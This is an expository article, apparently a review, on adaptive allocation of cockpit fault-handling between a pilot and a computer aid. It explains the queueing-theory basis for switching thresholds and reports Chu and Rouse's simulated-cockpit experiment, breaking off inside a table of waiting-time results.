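# Handing decisions to a computer when an operator's task queue grows: switching rules and their evidence

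## One operator, many tasks and a computer that can do some of them

Adaptive allocation means moving responsibility for tasks between a person and a computer during operation, as conditions change. In the mid-1970s, William Rouse, an engineer at the University of Illinois, proposed a version for aircraft cockpits in which a computer would start making decisions when too many tasks were waiting for the pilot and stop when the backlog had cleared. Yee-Yeen Chu, then a doctoral student there, developed the switching rules with him and tested them with people in a simulated cockpit. The idea belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and its mathematics comes from queueing theory, the branch of probability that deals with waiting lines.

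*Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation*, by Chu and Rouse, describes a cockpit drawn on a screen. It has the usual flight instruments, a map, and below them six dials for subsystems such as navigation, engines and fuel. A pointer that swings to the bottom of its dial signals a fault. The pilot then types the subsystem's number on a keypad, and a checklist replaces the dials. At each level of the checklist, the pilot finds and selects the branch marked with a zero, until the list ends and the dials return. While the checklist is up, the pilot cannot see whether another pointer has dropped. In some runs the pilot must also steer a simulated Boeing 707 along the mapped route with a joystick. In others an autopilot flies the plane, but it may fail. A computer is available that can work through the same checklists.

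### Why a busy operator falls behind so quickly

Each fault is an event, meaning something that needs a decision or an action. The queue consists of the events that nobody has dealt with yet. The arrival rate is the average number of new events per unit of time. Chu and Rouse used a low rate of 0.0167 subsystem events per second, or one a minute, and a high rate of twice that. The service rate is the average number of events that a person or a computer can complete per unit of time while working nonstop, so a person who takes ten seconds per fault has a service rate of six a minute.

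Chu and Rouse measured waiting time from when an event occurs to when the action it needs is complete. Their measure therefore includes the repair itself, whereas many textbooks count only the time before service begins. Server occupancy is the fraction of time that the person or computer is busy with tasks. Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person. It is harder to measure, and researchers estimate it from occupancy, performance, people's own ratings of effort or bodily signals such as heart rate.

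A standard result of queueing theory ties most of these quantities together. Suppose that there is one server, that events arrive at random and independently of one another, that service times also vary at random (in the pattern that mathematicians call exponential), and that the arrival rate is lower than the service rate. Then

average waiting time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate).

Occupancy in this case is simply the arrival rate divided by the service rate. For an operator who can clear six faults a minute, the formula gives these values:

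| Faults arriving per minute | Occupancy | Average waiting time | Average number in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 seconds | 1 |
| 4.8 | 80% | 50 seconds | 4 |
| 5.4 | 90% | 100 seconds | 9 |
| 5.7 | 95% | 200 seconds | 19 |

Raising occupancy from 90 to 95 per cent adds about one fault every three minutes and doubles the delay. The delay comes from irregularity. If a fault came exactly every eleven seconds and took exactly ten to repair, no fault would wait. But random arrivals come in bunches with gaps between them, and an operator cannot save the idle seconds of a gap for the next bunch. The operator can only clear the backlog in spare time afterwards, and at 95 per cent occupancy there is little of it.

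The same arithmetic explains why even a modest helper is appealing. If a computer takes one fault in ten, picked at random, from the operator who is 90 per cent busy, the average delay for the remaining faults falls from 100 seconds to about 53. For the operator who is 50 per cent busy, the same help reduces the delay from 20 seconds to about 18. Help therefore shortens delays a great deal near saturation but very little far from it. This is a reason to have the computer available at busy times, but it doesn't justify turning it off at quiet ones.

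A real cockpit differs from the formula in several ways. Six dials can show only a handful of faults at once, so the queue cannot reach nineteen, and the pilot must stop clearing faults whenever the aircraft needs attention. Chu and Rouse allowed for both in their own model and had to simulate it on a computer. The last stretch of spare time is still the most valuable, but the effect is milder.

### A fixed division or a backup

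The older way to share work between people and machines is static allocation, in which the division of tasks is fixed in advance. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, trace it to the psychologist Paul Fitts's 1951 list of what people and machines each do better. A designer uses the list to assign each task to whichever does it better.

Such a list doesn't help much with the six dials, because the pilot and the computer can both do the job. If the designer gives all the faults to the pilot, the pilot will fall behind whenever flying becomes demanding. Giving them all to the computer leaves the pilot with little to do under autopilot. If each takes three subsystems, two faults can be waiting for the pilot while the computer has none to handle.

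Rouse (1975), in *Human interaction with an intelligent computer in multi-task situations*, contrasted static and dynamic allocation of responsibility. Two years later, Rouse (1977), in *Human-Computer Interaction in Multitask Situations*, proposed that people and computers should have overlapping responsibilities. Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976), in *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, described a queueing version of this idea, in which the pilot and computer are two servers with very different abilities that draw on one queue of prioritised tasks. Chu and Rouse (1979), in *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, made the computer a backup that accepts responsibility when the human's workload becomes excessive and gives it up when the workload is acceptable again. A threshold on the number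 of waiting events determines when responsibility switches.

When the operator's and the computer's tasks overlap, the two can work against each other. In *Computer-Aided Decision-Making for Flight Operations*, a report to the US Air Force to which Rouse contributed, Chien, Davis and colleagues (1975) of the Illinois group imagine a pilot who dumps fuel to correct an imbalance between the tanks while the computer re-routes fuel to correct the same imbalance. The aircraft loses the fuel and stays unbalanced. They call this "competitive intelligence", and their remedy is a computer that keeps track of what the pilot is doing and adjusts its own actions to fit. The computer should not simply ask the pilot, because a pilot who must discuss every minor matter with it may end up with more work than before.

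The computer serves as a backup rather than the regular fault-fixer partly because of the pilot's role. Chu and Rouse wanted the human to keep overall responsibility for the aircraft without having to exercise all of it all the time, and they doubted that a computer should make the final judgement where a mistake could be irreversible. Chien and colleagues add that people need a coherent job, if only for motivation, rather than a collection of tasks left over from the machine.

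The other part concerns alertness and practice. A person with too little to do stops paying attention, so Chien and colleagues accept that the human may have to keep some tasks that the computer does better. By the same reasoning, the computer can be worth calling on even if it is no better than the human at a task, as long as it does the task tolerably when the human has no time for it.

The Illinois group had a little evidence that idle operators get worse. Chu and Rouse report that in an earlier experiment without any computer aid, false alarms were more common when the flying was easy and faults were few. The broader literature was thin and mixed when Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) reviewed it for the US Navy in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*. They describe a 1981 study by Wickens and Kessel in which people who only watched a tracking task noticed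 a sudden change in the controls more slowly than people who were doing the tracking. But in a 1987 study by Fuld, Liu and Wickens, participants caught more wrong assignments of customers to queues when they believed a computer was making the assignments than when they made the assignments themselves. That comparison was confounded because each person had already worked through the same sequence by hand. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the harm from passive watching might be confined to continuous tracking tasks, so it may not apply to a scheme that concerns checklists.

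Much of the case for switching rests on this point. Chu and Rouse concede that if running the computer and switching it on and off carried almost no penalty, the best policy would be to leave it on all the time. They argue against doing so because the human will probably be better at the task and lack only the time, and because people seem to perform well over long periods only within some acceptable range of workload. The computer made no errors in their simulated cockpit, so the first reason doesn't apply there, and only the second, which concerns the pilot's state of mind, remains.

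### What pilots thought, and who gives the order

Pilots were wary of the proposal at first. Parasuraman and colleagues quote Rouse, who recalled in 1988 that when he and his colleagues first described adaptive aiding to pilots in 1974 and 1975, the comments ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". By 1987 he found pilots "quite positive but still conservative". These are one advocate's memories of conversations rather than survey results, but they show that acceptance was a problem from the start.

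The system can order a handover to the computer when some measured quantity, the trigger, crosses a limit, or the person can order it by asking for help or agreeing to an offer. In Chu and Rouse's cockpit, the system ordered the handover, but the pilot could veto it. Once the computer was on and had found a fault in, say, the navigation system, a symbol over that dial flashed for up to four seconds before the computer acted. During that time the pilot could choose to handle the fault, and the computer would move on to something else. The pilot could also override any decision the computer had made.

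An operator who must ask for help has to notice the need, decide and give the command, which adds work when the load is greatest. A system that acts unasked avoids this extra work but can misjudge. Glenn Wilson, writing in the survey by Hancock and colleagues, warns that aid at the wrong time may interfere with the operator and increase the demands on them. Around 1990, designers of military cockpits tended to favour requiring the pilot's consent. Parasuraman and colleagues report that the Pilot's Associate, an American programme to build an intelligent cockpit aid, treated consent as crucial and envisaged action without it only where failure to act would have immediate, dire consequences. They also note that giving consent itself affects workload. More than twenty years later, Hancock and colleagues still listed the relative merits of system-based and user-based adaptation among the unresolved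 issues.

### Three claims that need separate tests

Advocates of adaptive allocation often combine claims that need different evidence. The most modest claim is that a pilot performs better with a computer that can clear faults than without one. The queueing formula makes shorter delays likely, but it leaves out the time the pilot spends monitoring the computer. Chien and colleagues point out that if the computer is prone to fail, this monitoring may take longer than the tasks themselves would have. An experimenter can test the claim simply by comparing performance with and without the aid.

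A stronger claim is that aid switched by workload beats aid that is always on. A comparison with an unaided pilot cannot establish this, because a computer left running might have helped as much or more. The experiment must include a condition in which the computer never turns off. It must also measure more than delay, because switching is supposed to benefit the pilot's alertness, skill and readiness to take over. Some of these benefits may appear only after a long quiet spell or when the computer breaks down. Parasuraman and colleagues, who favoured adaptive automation, wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated its advantages reliably in the laboratory, the simulator or the cockpit.

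Queue length is a practical signal for switching tasks to the computer, but it doesn't always reflect the operator's workload. A computer that monitors the subsystems can count the waiting events at any moment without attaching sensors to anybody, and the count bears directly on delay. However, Parasuraman and colleagues mention that operators manage their own load, for instance by postponing part of the work. A pilot who sensibly leaves three minor faults until after a turn will have a long queue but no great difficulty, while a pilot struggling with a failed autopilot may be fully occupied with no fault waiting at all. Pilots also differ, and the same three faults that overwhelm one may leave another with time to spare. To find out whether queue length is a good trigger, an experimenter has to hold the aid constant and vary only the signal that turns it on.

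## Queueing theory: when to turn the computer on and off

Researchers must choose a queue length before they can test it as a trigger. Queueing theorists had worked on an equivalent problem for machines since the early 1960s, in which a server costs money to run and its owner must decide when to start and stop it. *Optimal Switching On and Off the Entire Service Capacity* (2013) lists a paper by Yadin and Naor among the earliest on this problem. Chu and Rouse based their switching rule on this literature, with the computer in place of the machine.

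### What a start costs and what a delay costs

The owner has to weigh three costs: a cost for each minute an event waits, a cost for each minute the server is on, whether busy or idle, and a fixed cost for every start and stop, such as the fuel to warm up an engine or the effort a pilot needs to notice that responsibility has moved. Waiting until several events have gathered means fewer starts than starting the server for each one, but the early arrivals have to wait for the later ones.

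Heyman worked out the balance for a single server with random arrivals in a Berkeley thesis, *Optimal Operating Policies for Stochastic Service Systems* (1966). The cheapest policy is always one of three: never run the server, keep it on permanently, or start it when M events are present and stop it when none remain. The journal version, *Optimal Operating Policies for M/G/1 Queuing Systems* (1968), became a standard reference for later work, including the Illinois group's.

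The best M has a simple formula. The server has the same work to do whatever the threshold, so its occupancy, ρ, is always the same. It is idle for the rest of the time. Each idle stretch lasts until M events have arrived, which takes M/λ hours on average if λ is the arrival rate per hour. The server therefore makes λ(1 − ρ)/M starts an hour, and a higher M means fewer of them. A higher M also means more events in the system, on average (M − 1)/2 more than with a server that never stops. Let S be the cost of one start and stop together, and h the cost of keeping one event in the system for an hour. The part of the hourly cost that depends on M is then

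h(M − 1)/2 + Sλ(1 − ρ)/M,

which is lowest at

M = √(2Sλ(1 − ρ)/h).

In one of Heyman's numerical examples, customers arrive at a rate of one an hour and the server is busy half the time. Each start and stop together cost $5, and each customer costs $1 an hour. The server costs $6 an hour when on and $1 when off. The formula gives 2.2 as the number of customers at which to start the server. Starting at two customers costs $5.25 an hour, starting at three costs about 8 cents more, and leaving the server on costs $6. These totals exclude a waiting cost that is the same for every policy.

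The formula for M does not include the running cost, but that cost determines whether to switch at all. If running costs nothing, the server should stay on, which avoids the cost of starts and keeps no event waiting for one. If running has a cost but starts are free, the server should come on for the first event and go off after the last, and again no event waits for a start. So a single server should let events pile up only if both starts and running have a cost. If neither does, no rule can do better than "always on", as Chu and Rouse conceded for their cockpit.

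### Why the computer should stop at a lower count than it starts

Rules of this kind are called (M, m) rules. The server starts when the number of events reaches M and stops when it falls to m. Some authors, including Chu and Rouse, start it when the number exceeds M, which shifts the threshold by one. In Heyman's single-server result, m is zero, so the gap between the thresholds is as wide as possible. Heyman argues that if the owner stops the server with k events left, those k must wait through the whole of the next idle period. Serving them first and then waiting for new arrivals gets them out sooner and needs no extra starts. Rouse and colleagues report that Blackburn found the same form of rule in 1972 for queues in which some customers refuse to join or give up waiting.

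A household thermostat has a gap between its on and off temperatures for a similar reason. If the heating came on below 19 degrees and went off at 19, the boiler would fire every few minutes. If it comes on at 18 and goes off at 20, the room has to cool by two degrees before the boiler fires again.

A cockpit has two servers, the pilot and the computer, and the pilot never switches off. Heyman's last chapter covers such a case, with a regular machine that is always on and a spare that may be faster or slower. He concludes that the spare should either stay off, stay on, or start when at least two events are present and stop when at most one remains. Leaving it off makes sense if delay is tolerable and the regular machine can keep up. Leaving it on is better if delay and starts are expensive and running costs little. Stopping with one event left, rather than none, makes sense if the spare is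 expensive to run.

### Events that matter more than others

An engine fault is more urgent than a fault in cabin temperature, but a simple count of waiting events treats them alike. Bell (1973), in *Optimal Operation of an M/G/1 Priority Queue with Removable Server*, extended the theory to several classes of customer, each with its own waiting cost. As before, the server should either stay on at all times or go off only when the system is empty, but the condition for starting it now depends on how many events of each class are waiting. For two classes, Bell proved that the boundary at which the server should start is a straight line on a graph with the number waiting in each class on its own axis. With more classes, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

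A straight boundary means that a weighted sum is enough. Chu and Rouse's rule starts the computer when

c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … + c_K n_K > M,

where n₁ is the number of events waiting in the first subsystem and c₁ is a cost rate that reflects its priority. Suppose an engine fault has a weight of 3, a cabin fault has a weight of 1, and M is 5. Two engine faults add up to 6 and start the computer, while four cabin faults do not. The computer checks the sum only when an event arrives or somebody completes one, since nothing changes in between.

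To choose the weights and the threshold, a designer needs to know how long the queues will be under each choice. In *A Control Policy for a Priority Queue with Removable Server*, Tijms derived the average number of customers in each of two classes under a weighted rule. According to Rouse and colleagues, he also found the best thresholds for three simple weightings, which count both classes equally, only the first class, or only the second.

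Theorists have also compared queue length with other triggers. Teghem's tutorial on servers that can be switched, *Optimal Control of Queues*, covers N-policies, which count the events, D-policies, which add up the work they contain, and T-policies, which use elapsed time. Heyman (1977), in *The T-Policy for the M/G/1 Queue*, showed that the best time-based rule costs more than the best count-based one. Rouse and colleagues cite a proof by Balachandran that the amount of work can be a better trigger than the count for some patterns of service time, but the designer must know in advance how long each job will take. These comparisons support queue length over other measures of the tasks, but they don't include measures of the person, such as heart rate or flying errors.

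### A worked example

Suppose events arrive at random at an average of 0.8 a minute, and a human and a computer each take one minute on average to complete one, with exponentially distributed service times. The human works whenever there is anything to do. The computer works only while at least M events are present, including those in progress, where M is at least two. When the number drops below M, the computer returns its event to the queue. Handing events over takes no time.

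Let p(n) be the fraction of time for which n events are present. Over a long period the number must go up from n to n + 1 as often as it comes down again, so

0.8 × p(n) = (completion rate with n + 1 present) × p(n + 1).

The completion rate is 1 a minute below M and 2 a minute from M upwards. Each state below M is therefore 0.8 times as likely as the one before it, and from M on each is 0.4 times as likely. The fractions must add up to one, which gives

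p(0) = 1 / [5(1 − 0.8^M) + (2/3) × 0.8^(M − 1)].

For M = 5, the system is empty 27.5 per cent of the time. It holds one event 22.0 per cent of the time, two events 17.6 per cent, three 14.1 per cent, four 11.3 per cent, and five or more 7.5 per cent. The average number present is 1.87. John Little proved that, for queues in general, this average equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time in the system. Dividing 1.87 by the arrival rate of 0.8 per minute gives an average time of 2.34 minutes. This time includes the repair, so it corresponds to waiting time as Chu and Rouse measured it.

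The human is idle only when the system is empty, so human occupancy is 1 − p(0), or 72 per cent. The computer starts each time an arrival finds exactly four events present, which happens 0.8 × 0.113 = 0.09 times a minute, or about once every 11 minutes. The same steps give the other no-gap rows of this table. The last row has a wide gap between the thresholds.

| Rule | Average time in the system | Human occupancy | Computer occupancy | Average time between starts |
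|---|---|---|---|---|
| No computer | 5.00 minutes | 80% | 0% | none |
| On at 5, off at 4 | 2.34 minutes | 72% | 8% | 11 minutes |
| On at 4, off at 3 | 1.98 minutes | 70% | 10% | 8.0 minutes |
| On at 3, off at 2 | 1.59 minutes | 65% | 15% | 5.6 minutes |
| On at 2, off at 1 | 1.19 minutes | 57% | 23% | 3.6 minutes |
| On at 5, off at 1 | 1.94 minutes | 68% | 12% | 28 minutes |

A computer that works 8 per cent of the time cuts the average delay by more than half, because it works only when the backlog is long, and long backlogs account for most of the delay.

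The rule "on at 2, off at 1" is equivalent to leaving the computer on permanently and giving the human any event that is alone in the system. No event waits while either of them is free, so no other threshold can give a delay shorter than 1.19 minutes. Raising the threshold from two to five nearly doubles the delay, but the human is busy 72 per cent of the time instead of 57 and the computer starts a third as often. The higher threshold is justified only if at least one of these changes is worth having. If computer running time carries no penalty, a threshold of three beats a threshold of two only when each start is at least as undesirable as keeping one event waiting for 3.3 minutes. Five becomes the best of the rules without a gap when that figure reaches about 8.5 minutes.

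Without cost figures for computer time or for starting the computer, Chu and Rouse looked for the policy with the lowest waiting cost that kept the pilot's workload near a specified level, which they set at 70 per cent occupancy. In the example, a threshold of four would meet that target. In their simulated cockpit, the same approach gave thresholds between one and seven. The target comes from a belief about how people keep up their performance over long periods, which queueing theory neither supports nor contradicts.

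The last row shows the effect of a gap between the on and off thresholds. Without a gap, a computer that starts at five events stops as soon as the number falls to four. While it runs, events are completed two and a half times as often as they arrive, so five runs in seven end at the next change in the number of events, after 21 seconds on average. In more than a third of runs, the human finishes an event first and the computer hands back its unfinished event without completing anything. If the computer instead continues until one event remains, it starts every 28 minutes and runs for 3 minutes 20 seconds on average. The delay is slightly shorter than under "on at 4, off at 3", which starts the computer three and a half times as often.

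A narrower gap between the start and stop thresholds is sometimes better than the widest one. Suppose that starts are free and that a minute of computer time costs as much as keeping one event waiting for 20 minutes. The cheapest rule without a gap then starts the computer at seven events and stops it at six, and it costs 5 per cent less than the best rule that runs down to one event. So Heyman's conclusion that a spare should run until at most one event remains doesn't apply to this arrangement. The gap saves starts, so it should shrink as starts become cheaper. The level of the thresholds also depends on the running cost. *A c/μ-Rule for Service Resource Allocation in Group-Server Queues* (2018) gives an example with three groups of servers, which come on at one, four and eight customers when running is cheap. When running is expensive, the two less efficient groups come on only at longer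 queues.

### When the computer is slower than the human

The computer in the example can give back an unfinished event. In practice this may be impossible. For example, a computer halfway through re-routing fuel may have to complete the job. A slow computer can then delay an event that the human would have finished sooner. This is another reason for a threshold, and it applies even if starting and running the computer is free.

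Lin and Kumar (1984), in *Optimal control of a queueing system with two heterogeneous servers*, proved that the average time an event spends in the system is shortest if the faster server takes an event whenever it is free and the slower one takes an event only when the queue exceeds a certain length. This length is easy to compute. Li (2014), in *Optimal Control of a Heterogeneous Two Server System*, showed that the best rule keeps this form when power consumption also counts, if the faster server is also the more efficient one.

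*Optimal routing of fixed size jobs to two parallel servers* (Hyytiä, 2014) covers the case where every job has the same length, which makes the arithmetic easiest to follow. Suppose a human needs 10 seconds for each fault and a computer needs 60. When faults are rare, a new fault should go to the idle computer only if the human already has more than 50 seconds of work, the difference between the two service times. At exactly 50 seconds, the new fault would be finished after 60 seconds either way. *Optimal Control of a Heterogeneous Two Server Queue in Light Traffic* (1989) has a related result for service times that vary at random. When the arrival rate is low enough, the best threshold is the one that would apply if no further events were coming.

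The computer should take faults earlier when the system is busier, because each fault it takes also shortens the wait for later ones. Hyytiä shows that when one server is far slower than the other, the threshold approaches the slower server's service time multiplied by the unused share of their combined capacity. So at half load, if the computer needs 60 seconds per fault and the human is far faster, the computer should take a fault once the human has about 30 seconds of work.

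The problem is much harder with one human and several computers. *Optimality of a Threshold Policy for a Queueing System* (Wang, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) solves it for one fast server and two identical slow ones. The best rule has a threshold for using one slow server and an equal or higher threshold for using both. The core ideas of the proof came from a language model, GPT-5.5 Pro. The researchers checked the proofs themselves and verified three key lemmas with Lean, a proof checker.

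Although Chu and Rouse expected the human to usually be better at the tasks than the computer, which could include being faster, they computed their thresholds from a model in which the computer and the pilot worked at the same rate. The slower-server argument therefore can't explain why the computer in their cockpit should ever be off.

### When the human's speed depends on the workload

The analysis so far assumes that the human works at one speed regardless of the load. The Illinois group had some evidence for this from Walden and Rouse's earlier experiment, which had no computer. Chu and Rouse report that average service time in that experiment seemed not to depend on how often faults arrived, but incorrect actions tended to increase with the arrival rate. The participants apparently kept up their pace at the expense of accuracy.

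If people do slow down under pressure, a backup helps far more than the table suggests. Suppose the human in the example drops from 1 event a minute to 0.75 whenever five or more are present. Without a computer, the human then can't keep pace with 0.8 arrivals a minute, and a long enough bunch of arrivals will start a backlog that grows without limit. With a computer that starts at five, the two together complete 1.75 events a minute, and the average delay rises only from 2.34 to 2.45 minutes. A threshold just below the point where the human starts to slow down would prevent most of the added delay.

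If having too little to do made the human slower, that would be a reason to switch the computer off. In the example, the human is busy 57 per cent of the time when the computer is always available. The human's working rate would have to fall from 1 event a minute to about 0.71, a large loss of nearly 30 per cent, before the delay was as long as under a threshold of three with a human at full speed. A smaller loss could still matter if it meant missed faults or slow reactions to a failed autopilot, which the average delay for routine faults does not measure.

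### Rouse's simulations

Between 1975 and 1977, before any experiment with a computer aid, Rouse simulated a human and a computer that monitored a set of processes and acted when one needed attention. He varied the number of tasks, the average time between events, the difference in speed between human and computer, each one's probability of error, and how much information each had about what the other was doing.

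Rouse and colleagues report that as the human and the computer received more feedback about each other's actions and plans, they came into conflict less often and overall performance improved. Conflicts can arise in a design like Chu and Rouse's because the computer ranks the subsystems by the same priorities as the pilot. If two faults are waiting and neither partner knows what the other is doing, both will go for the more urgent one, and the other fault will wait as if there were only one server.

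A status light is enough to show the pilot what the computer is doing. Rouse and colleagues wanted the computer to infer the pilot's actions from a model of how people notice events and divide their attention, so that the pilot wouldn't have to report them.

In the worked example, a computer half as fast as the human raises the delay under "on at 5, off at 4" from 2.34 to 2.65 minutes. The delay is the same if the computer matches the human's speed but half its repairs fail and the faults go back into the queue, because in both cases it clears half an event a minute. A slow or error-prone computer is therefore still a useful backup, as long as somebody catches its failures.

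Rouse and colleagues also concluded from the simulations that performance improves when the computer's decisions adapt to the state of the aircraft, the pilot and the computer. This supports coordination between pilot and computer. It is weaker support for turning the computer off at quiet times, because the main reason to do so is that people's performance declines when they are idle, and a simulated person with fixed speed and error rates cannot show that decline.

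### Which assumptions matter most

*Random arrivals.* The example assumes that faults arrive independently, but one electrical failure can set off several alarms. If faults come in pairs, at the same overall rate, the average delay without a computer rises from 5.00 to 7.50 minutes. With a computer that starts at five, it rises only from 2.34 to 2.65. Clustering therefore makes the computer more valuable, but it changes the best threshold. *Optimal Sleeping Mechanism for Multiple Servers with MMPP-Based Bursty Traffic Arrival* (2017) proves that when traffic alternates between busy and quiet phases, the best policy still uses queue thresholds, with different values for each phase. To get the full benefit, a designer must therefore work out which phase the system is in. Heyman found that when arrivals are more regular than random ones, his simple formula loses little if the server is busy,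 delay is expensive and operating costs are small.

Thresholds computed from the wrong rates can still limit delays, because the computer responds to the actual queue. If 0.95 events arrive a minute instead of 0.8, the average delay rises from 5 minutes to 20 for an unaided human, but only from 2.34 to 2.59 minutes with a computer that starts at five events. However, the computer then starts every 7 minutes instead of every 11, so a designer who underestimates the arrival rate will also underestimate how often interruptions occur. Chu and Rouse proposed storing a table of thresholds for different conditions and having the on-board computer estimate which conditions held. More recently, *Adaptive service rate control of an M/M/1 queue with server breakdowns* (2024) describes a method that tunes itself as it runs, for a server whose breakdown rate depends on its speed in a way that is initially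 unknown.

Chu and Rouse assumed that tasks did not affect one another and that every event was easy to see. If tasks do affect one another, two servers may not clear events twice as fast as one, because one repair may have to wait for another or may undo it. The event count can also overstate the work. Three alarms from a single failure count as three events, so a computer with a threshold of three would turn on even though one repair may clear them all. If events are hard to see, the computer's count will include faults the pilot has not noticed and omit any the computer has missed.

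The theory assumes that the computer is reliable. The worst case is an error that nobody notices, because the fault leaves the queue and the delay looks shorter while the aircraft still has the fault. A pilot who knows this can happen will want to check the computer's work. If each check takes half as long as a repair, the pair can complete about 1.5 events a minute instead of 2, which adds roughly as much delay as halving the computer's speed would. If checking takes as long as repairing, the computer adds nothing. Breakdowns need a separate model. *Optimal Control of a Two-Server Queueing System with Failures* (Özkan and Kharoufeh, 2014) models two servers, the faster of which fails at random while the slower never fails. That would fit a fast but fallible computer working beside a slower, steadier human. Lin and Kumar's advice to keep the faster server busy whenever possible assumes that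 it never fails.

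## The Chu and Rouse cockpit experiment

Rex Walden, a master's student in the Illinois group, first measured how people coped with the simulated cockpit when no computer took over any of the faults. Walden and Rouse (1978), in *A Queueing Model of Pilot Decisionmaking in a Multitask Flight Management Situation*, used the dials and checklists that Chu and Rouse later adopted. They varied how often faults arrived and how hard the route was to fly. In a plan described in 1976, Rouse and colleagues wanted the easy route to resemble ordinary cruising and the harder one to resemble the manoeuvres before a landing, when steering needs more attention. Walden set the times of the faults beforehand, though they seemed random.

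Faults went unattended for longer when the participant also had to fly. Chu and Rouse report that route difficulty did not affect this delay. Checklist errors did not change consistently with route difficulty either.

Flying of any kind may repeatedly draw a pilot's attention from the dials, so that an easy route interrupts the checklists about as often as a hard one. The simulated aircraft was also simple, with airspeed and pitch and roll rates that varied in direct proportion to the movement of the control sticks. The harder route may therefore not have been very hard, and a storm or an engine failure could well make a difference that Walden's routes did not. The result is still convenient for a designer, because a computer can easily detect that the pilot has taken over from the autopilot but would have trouble judging how much effort the flying takes.

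Walden and Rouse also built a queueing model with the pilot as its only server. It predicted the participants' performance on the faults reasonably well, which encouraged Chu and Rouse to extend it to a pilot and a computer.

### Sixteen runs for each participant

Chu and Rouse reported their experiment in NASA's *Fourteenth Annual Conference on Manual Control* (1978). They trained eight male engineering students. Each did sixteen runs of less than twenty minutes, in a balanced order so that practice and fatigue would not favour one condition. Participants heard which tasks to perform before each run and filled in a questionnaire afterwards.

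In some runs, a perfect autopilot kept the aircraft on course and on schedule, and the participant dealt only with the faults. In others, he flew by hand and was told that flying was more important than the faults.

The remaining runs had an autopilot that failed roughly every three minutes on average. When it failed, the aircraft drifted off course at one degree per second. The participant had to notice the drift, take over and steer back towards a small circle that moved along the map to show where the aircraft should be. Once the aircraft was close enough to the circle, the autopilot took over again.

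Chu and Rouse also varied the rate at which faults arrived (none, low or high) and the help available from the computer (none, "fixed" or "adaptive"). Both kinds of help switched the computer on when faults piled up and off when they cleared, so neither was a static allocation, despite the name "fixed". Under the fixed policy, the threshold for switching on was always three. Under the adaptive policy, it was three while the autopilot was flying but fell to one whenever the participant flew by hand.

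Sixteen runs could not cover every combination. Seven had an autopilot that could fail. One of these had no subsystem faults and served as a baseline, and the other six covered no aid, fixed aid and adaptive aid at both arrival rates. Four runs had a perfect autopilot, and five had manual flight, including one without subsystem faults. None of these nine runs used the adaptive policy, which would have made no difference with a perfect autopilot and would have been a constant threshold of one in manual flight.

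### How the computer stayed out of the way

The computer worked at a constant speed and made no errors. It had the same priorities as the participant, so it monitored the keyboard and control stick to avoid choosing the same fault. If he had typed a subsystem's number and that subsystem's checklist was still open, the computer classified him as working on that fault. If the stick was away from its normal position, it classified him as flying.

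This arrangement replaced explicit dialogue between human and computer, which *Validation and application of a model of human decision making* (1983) describes as the traditional way to avoid duplicated work.

The four-second flashing symbol warned the participant that the computer was about to act. He could not see it while a checklist hid the dials, so Chu and Rouse also put a message with the subsystem's name in the lower right-hand corner of the screen. The message flashed during the four seconds and stayed on while the computer worked. If he missed both, he could still override the computer afterwards.

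The warning delayed each fault that the computer took by four seconds. The average wait without aid was between 10 and 28 seconds. Chu and Rouse did not vary the length of the warning, so nobody can tell from their data how much it reduced the computer's potential benefit, or whether participants needed that long to decide.

### How simulation set the thresholds

In principle, the computer started when a weighted sum of the waiting faults exceeded the threshold M, but in this experiment every subsystem had the same weight, so the sum was simply a count. Chu and Rouse ran a simulation of 10,000 events to find the thresholds at which the pilot would be busy 70 per cent of the time. They took the simulated pilot's speed and error rate from the participants' performance and gave the computer the same speed. Flying interrupted the checklists whenever the aircraft needed attention, and the computer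 stopped only when no fault needed service. The simulation gave these values of M:

| | Low arrival rate | High arrival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot flies | 7 | 3 |
| Pilot flies | 3 | 1 |

With a threshold of seven, the computer never starts. There are six dials, and a pointer already at the bottom cannot drop again, so there are never more than six faults to count. The model has the same limit built in.

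Under the procedure for choosing when the computer should help, the target is for the pilot to be busy 70 per cent of the time. If a pilot without help is busy less than that, any help moves him further from the target, so the procedure leaves the computer off even if help could shorten the delays.

A rough calculation can test this explanation, but it depends on whether the arrival rates of one and two faults a minute apply to each dial or to all six together. On autopilot at the low rate, an average of 9.71 seconds passed between the start of a fault and the end of its repair, so the average repair cannot have taken longer than that. If the rates covered all six dials, the pilot would have been busy less than a third of the time at two faults a minute, and there would have been no reason to start the computer at three faults. The figures make much more sense if the rates apply to each dial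 separately.

Suppose, then, that each working dial fails at random at the stated rate, that the pilot repairs the faults one at a time without help, and that repair times follow the exponential pattern. Let r be the rate for one dial multiplied by the average repair time. The fraction of time for which n dials are down is proportional to

6 × 5 × … × (7 − n) × rⁿ,

with the value 1 for n = 0. If a repair takes six seconds on average, r is 0.1 at the low rate and 0.2 at the high rate, and the formula gives these results:

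| On autopilot, without the computer | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|
| Time the pilot is busy | 52% | 81% |
| Time with four or more faults present | 2% | 16% |
| Average waiting time, calculated | 9.8 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| Average waiting time, observed | 9.7 seconds | 15.8 seconds |

The six seconds were chosen to match the observed delay at the low rate, so only the high-rate figure tests the calculation. It is within about a second of the observed delay. A pilot who is busy 52 per cent of the time is already below the target, which explains the threshold of seven. At 81 per cent he is above the target, and some help from the computer can bring him down to it. By the same calculation, a participant on autopilot cleared about five faults a minute at the low rate and eight at the high rate.

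In the malfunction runs, Chu and Rouse did not use the whole table. They describe thresholds of three and one, the simulation's values for the high arrival rate, without distinguishing between arrival rates. At the low rate, the simulation recommended no computer while the autopilot was flying and a threshold of three while the pilot was flying. The adaptive policy in the low-rate runs therefore brought in the computer more readily than Chu and Rouse's own procedure would have.

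### How long faults waited

The table shows the average waiting time in each condition and the queueing model's prediction. All times are in seconds and include the repair.

| Who flies | Arrival rate | Computer | Observed | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Low | None | 9.71 | 9.73 |
| Autopilot | Low | Fixed | 9.82 | 9.34 |
| Autopilot | High | None | 15.79 | 14.71 |
| Autopilot | High | Fixed | 13.16 | 13.79 |
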